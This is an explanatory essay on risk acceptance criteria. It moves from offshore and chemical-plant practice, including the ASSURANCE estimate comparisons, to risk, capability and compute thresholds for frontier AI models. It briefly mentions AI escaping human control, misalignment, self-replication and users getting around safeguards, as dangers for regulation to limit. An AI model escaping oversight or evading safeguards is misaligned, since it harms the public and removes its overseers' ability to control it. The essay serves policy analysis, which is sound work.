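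In Norway, operators have had to formulate their own criteria for major accidents, according to *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012). This follows from the principle of internal control, under which companies are responsible for their own safety. An operator knows its platform better than a regulator does, but it doesn't suffer all the harm from an accident. The company in Lewis's example set its limit at the losses it could survive, and people nearby might want a much lower one. An operator can also choose a limit it already meets. Lord Cullen's solution after Piper Alpha was to let operators set criteria under the regulator's scrutiny, which works only if the regulator is prepared to reject lenient ones.

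Norway's petroleum safety regulator has also considered whether to keep risk acceptance criteria. JCSS's *Program and documentation* (2023), from a workshop on structural safety, lists a talk by a member of the regulator's staff called "The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?"

### Whether the estimates are good enough

Comparing a risk with a limit makes sense only if the estimate of the risk is accurate enough. Two European exercises tested how far estimates for the same facility would differ. In the first, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams assessed an ammonia facility. It had a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to run its software once with the default settings and once with more carefully prepared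 data. According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the teams' results differed very widely, but the causes could not be traced in enough detail.

Its successor, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001 and also studied an ammonia storage plant. Seven teams took part, including HSE's own major hazards unit and the Dutch research institute TNO. They visited the site, received the same documents and asked the staff questions. Each team analysed the plant with its own methods and also assessed a common list of 11 accidents. Six teams calculated probabilities, while the seventh counted the independent failures needed for each accident. The final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), gives the following ranges.

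| Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of a truck's unloading arm breaking or disconnecting | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Distance at which gas from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| Average distance to an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Average distance to an individual risk of 1 in a million per year | 820 m | 1,676 m |
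| Deaths N at which F(N) is 1 in 100,000 per year | 20 | 2,000 |

All six teams that calculated probabilities put the plant above the Dutch limit, which allows 10 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 100,000. But the organisers had deliberately invented a dense population nearby, so this doesn't show that teams would agree about a plant close to the limit. The British line is a harder test of agreement. It allows 1,000 deaths at the same frequency, where the plant would pass on the lowest estimate and fail on the highest. Without the most pessimistic team, the estimates at that frequency range from 20 to 200 deaths, and the plant would pass on all of them.

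Many of the differences came from choices the analysts made. Teams assumed different lengths of pipe, used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once, while others assumed that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid. Other differences came from gaps in scientific knowledge. Estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate after spilling from a ship onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. Analysts' own error margins may not reveal the problem, since an earlier exercise on system reliability found that each team's margin was much narrower than the spread between teams.

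Standardised methods are the obvious remedy, and the project tested a limited version. When the organisers fixed the pipe lengths, the number of deliveries and similar details, the spread in accident frequencies fell from as much as four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to roughly one or two. Lauridsen and colleagues name the truck's unloading arm as the one exception, because one team had divided its failure into four causes, had data for only one of them and relied on guesses for the other three. But their summary also shows a more than 3,000-fold range for the rupture of a truck's tank, so the improvement was less complete than they suggested.

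More recent evidence covers only one step of the calculation, how far a cloud of ammonia spreads. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* reports an exercise, run from 2021 to 2024, in which 21 teams made 27 sets of predictions for releases measured in field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. Predictions were off by as much as one or two orders of magnitude, and teams that used the same model mostly got different results. Still, most models met the usual standards of accuracy with suitable inputs. A regulator would therefore have to prescribe the inputs as well as the software. Even then, identical results would only show that the analysts had followed the same instructions, and a mistake in the prescribed method would affect every plant.

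Even with uncertainty this large, a limit can separate the clear cases from those that need judgement. If an estimate is 1,000 times below the limit, a hundredfold error won't change the result. Some estimates also vary less than others. The distance to an individual risk of one in a million, which matters for the Dutch individual limit, varied only by a factor of two. The teams that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were most likely and all picked the same one as least likely, which helps an operator decide what to fix first.

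The critics' alternatives need the same estimates, because expected disutility and cost-benefit analysis both multiply harm by frequency. In the earlier example of the valve, the benefit was £10,000. It would be £1 million if the accident were 100 times more likely, and £100 if it were 100 times less likely. Leaving out frequencies, as the Dutch attention areas partly do, doesn't solve the problem either, because the estimated distance at which gas from the pressurised tank could kill still varied almost sevenfold.

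## Whether such limits can be set for frontier AI

Expert teams disagreed by a factor of more than 10,000 about how often one part of an ammonia plant would fail, even though chemical engineers have decades of failure data. Developers of frontier AI have far less data, and the harms that people fear from their models are larger. Still, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to state the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define that point by an estimate of risk or by other measures, such as the model's capabilities. Most use capabilities, according to a 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

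### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three things that a threshold can measure.

| Threshold | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: how much calculation went into training the model | The EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk" | A first filter for models that need closer scrutiny |
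| Capability: what the model can do | The model can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | The main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk: how likely a harm is, and how severe | The model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points | The best basis in principle, once estimates are reliable |

Compute is easy to measure and forecast early in development, but it predicts harm poorly. Capabilities predict it better, and developers can test for them. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

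A company can use a risk threshold directly. Before a major decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, it estimates the risk and compares the result with the threshold. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again.

The indirect route starts earlier, with a risk model that maps the steps from a capability to a harm. The company uses this model to work out which capability would push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. From then on, the company tests for that capability. NRC staff similarly derived a limit on large releases of radioactivity from the objective for prompt deaths.

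Some invented numbers show what the indirect route requires. Suppose a company's model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that 100 people attempt such an attack each year, and that without AI each has a 1 in a million chance of success. If the model raised each person's chance to 1 in 100,000, it would add 100 × 0.000009 = 0.0009 to the yearly chance of an attack, nine times the limit. The company would need safeguards that stop at least eight attempts in nine. If 1,000 people made the attempt, the safeguards would have to stop about 99% of them. How strong the safeguards must be therefore depends on how many people will try, which the company cannot learn by testing the model.

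### Informing decisions without determining them

The main argument for a risk threshold is that it concerns the harm itself, most of which falls on people outside the company. A capability threshold may guard against an ability that turns out to be harmless. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a developer hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, although Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this even without a threshold. Setting the number in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe safeguards, developers can also look for cheaper or better ones.

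The main argument against setting such limits for frontier AI is that the risk estimates are unreliable. Few incidents have happened, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers, so neither has all the information an estimate needs. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure.

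Others object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, whose supplier is not responsible for everything customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can restrict the limit to certain effects, such as large single disasters for which no downstream developer could be held accountable. People will also disagree about how much risk to accept, but companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model.

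Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company could keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates if the capability brings large benefits or the estimates seem unreliable.

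This exception removes much of the protection against motivated reasoning, because a company eager to release a model can usually find reasons to distrust an estimate it dislikes. The advice would be safer if a regulator decided when the exception applies.

### The choices behind a number

Anyone setting a limit must first decide which harms it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of the debris, toxic gas and blast hazards of a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three hazards together. By the same logic, a limit for biological attacks alone should be lower than one for all deaths that AI causes.

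A yearly limit on AI risk fits the business calendar, but it could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit may also have to count harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their models globally. It also needs a rule about indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the increase over a stated baseline. They would express it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But the baseline could be a world without AI, one with today's models, or one with only competitors' models.

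Larger benefits can justify a higher risk limit, if someone can measure them. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's acceptable ratio of risk to benefit and measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

### Stretching the industrial lines

A regulator could avoid some of these choices by copying a limit from another industry, but limits differ widely between industries. According to a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the unacceptable level for accidents that kill 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain and 1 in a billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

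Some people worry that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. The table applies three industrial criteria to an event that kills 8 billion people.

| Criterion | Highest yearly frequency | Expected deaths per year at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| British line, 0.01/N | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch line, 0.001/N² | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Dutch individual limit, 1 in a million | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |

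Extending the societal lines to 8 billion deaths takes them far beyond their intended range. HSE drew the British line through a point at 50 deaths, and 8 billion is 160 million times as many. The individual limit does not depend on the number of deaths, so it would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction per century. At 8 billion deaths, the two societal lines differ by a factor of 80 billion, so the advice to "use the industrial standard" does not provide a workable limit for a risk of this kind.

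Nobody could show that a developer met either line. Suppose analysts estimate the frequency of disaster at 1 in a trillion per year, but there is a 1% chance that they overlooked a route to disaster with a frequency of 1 in a million per year. The overall frequency is then about 1 in 100 million per year, which is 8,000 times the British limit.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues compare five sectors, including nuclear power and aviation. They find that, for their worst accidents, all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure. They want the same for AI. However, developers cannot yet guarantee that a model meets such requirements, because its behaviour comes from billions of values fitted to data and nobody designs its parts one by one.

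### The case for explicit limits now

Smaller disasters are easier to quantify. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say every developer should state a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. One example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A "key risk indicator" measures the danger, usually with a capability test, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by how often users get around them. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. In the invented case of the biological attack, the tolerance and the model's skill determined what share of attempts the safeguards had to stop. If a developer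 cannot reach the required level of safeguards, it must pause development.

Campos and colleagues illustrate this with an example they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the developer must protect it at a set security level to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. To find actual numbers, they would ask experts which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.

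They admit that such links are hard to establish with current methods. The resulting limits would rest heavily on expert judgement. But outsiders could at least examine and dispute that judgement, which they cannot do while a company's tolerance for risk is implicit in its choice of safeguards.

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, and developers should publish their own until regulators do. This interim step has the same weakness as the Norwegian system for offshore platforms, because a company can pick a limit it already meets.

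The EU has adopted part of this approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool, released on 10 July 2025, to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model (*AI Act Documents*).

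Ziosi and colleagues report that the code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model, later improvements in its abilities and users who get around the safeguards. Companies may express their risk estimates as a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". The code therefore requires a company to have a criterion but lets the company specify it, and does not require numerical estimates.

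### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Developers have a practical reason to rely on capability thresholds, since testing a model involves much less uncertainty than estimating the harm it will do. Google DeepMind attaches no explicit risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it regards those thresholds as exploratory. Cohere leaves out the risk of self-replicating models, arguing that research on its likelihood lacks mature methods.

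*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. OpenAI's "High" level includes models that can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and exploit them automatically. Magic, a smaller developer, has a more precise threshold that includes a tenfold cut in the cost to an expert of finding previously unknown flaws. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which gives the severity of a harm but no acceptable probability.

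Jackson and colleagues object that a company can later interpret words such as "material" however it needs to. They also criticise the thresholds for being yes-or-no, so that a model counts as safe until it crosses one. Koessler and colleagues point out that ignoring likelihood can also make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

Many developers also measure risk against a baseline. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one model prevents little harm. European transport regulators apply a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. AI developers, however, use various baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

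If the baseline is updated to include each new model, the total risk can grow unnoticed. Suppose the yearly chance of some cyber disaster is 1%, and a rule lets each new model raise the current chance by half a percentage point. If ten models each add that much, the chance reaches 6%, although every release complied. With the baseline fixed at the original 1%, the second release would have broken the rule.

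Using marginal risk still requires estimating likelihoods. Experiments that compare people working with and without an AI model can measure how much it helps them, but translating that into a change in the chance of a disaster requires a risk model.

### What companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented a process for setting one. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable.

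The criteria are based on a framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the assessment, so the scores measure how closely the policies follow that group's approach. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company with good practices but a thin policy document would score badly.

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development. This supports the companies' argument that risk is hard to estimate, but it does not explain why they have not stated how much risk they would accept. They could do that before anyone can measure the risk well.

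xAI's draft policy set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, dropped them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Companies also tend to assess each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find little on how to combine them. If a model poses ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is nearly 10%.

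### Better estimates for cyber risk

Cyberattacks are a good test of whether the estimates can improve, because organisations already collect a lot of data on them. Ziosi and colleagues cite work that produced nine quantitative models of cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables with a probability for each state a variable can take.

A small network with invented numbers illustrates the method. Suppose 30% of recipients fall for a fraudulent email if it is expertly written, and 10% if it is not. If 20% of such emails are expertly written, then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% of recipients fall for them. If a new AI model raises the share of expertly written emails to 60%, then 22% of recipients fall for them. A full network would link many such steps, from a model's test results to victims' losses.

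Where data are scarce, analysts can start with expert opinion and give it the weight of a small sample, so that it matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose experts guess that 20% of emails are expertly written, and analysts count that guess as 10 observations. If investigators then find that 18 of 30 real emails were expertly written, the estimate rises to (2 + 18)/(10 + 30), or 50%.

This makes estimation possible without a long record of disasters, but it does not ensure that the estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues warn that little or no data exist on some AI-enabled incidents, and that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. There is no objective dataset for checking a network's predictions about intolerable outcomes. Estimation is even harder in other fields, such as loss of control over an AI system, which has no relevant history.

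Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative but do not propose a single definitive one. They think society should decide at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and that better statistics cannot settle the question.

### Whether the law supplies a number

So far, lawmakers have mostly left companies to set the limits. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures computation, not risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Jackson and colleagues, so the developers choose the values. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer that violates its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. This penalty could discourage companies from publishing precise limits, because vague ones are harder to violate.

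In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules modelled on agencies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The company's accompanying proposal (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluating and governing frontier AI as a young discipline.

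Applying aviation's approach to frontier AI would mean setting a numerical limit. The FAA holds that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft engineers can calculate such a rate from the failure rates of individual parts. AI developers have no comparable list of parts, so a regulator that copied the FAA's method would first have to decide what could count as evidence that a model met the limit.
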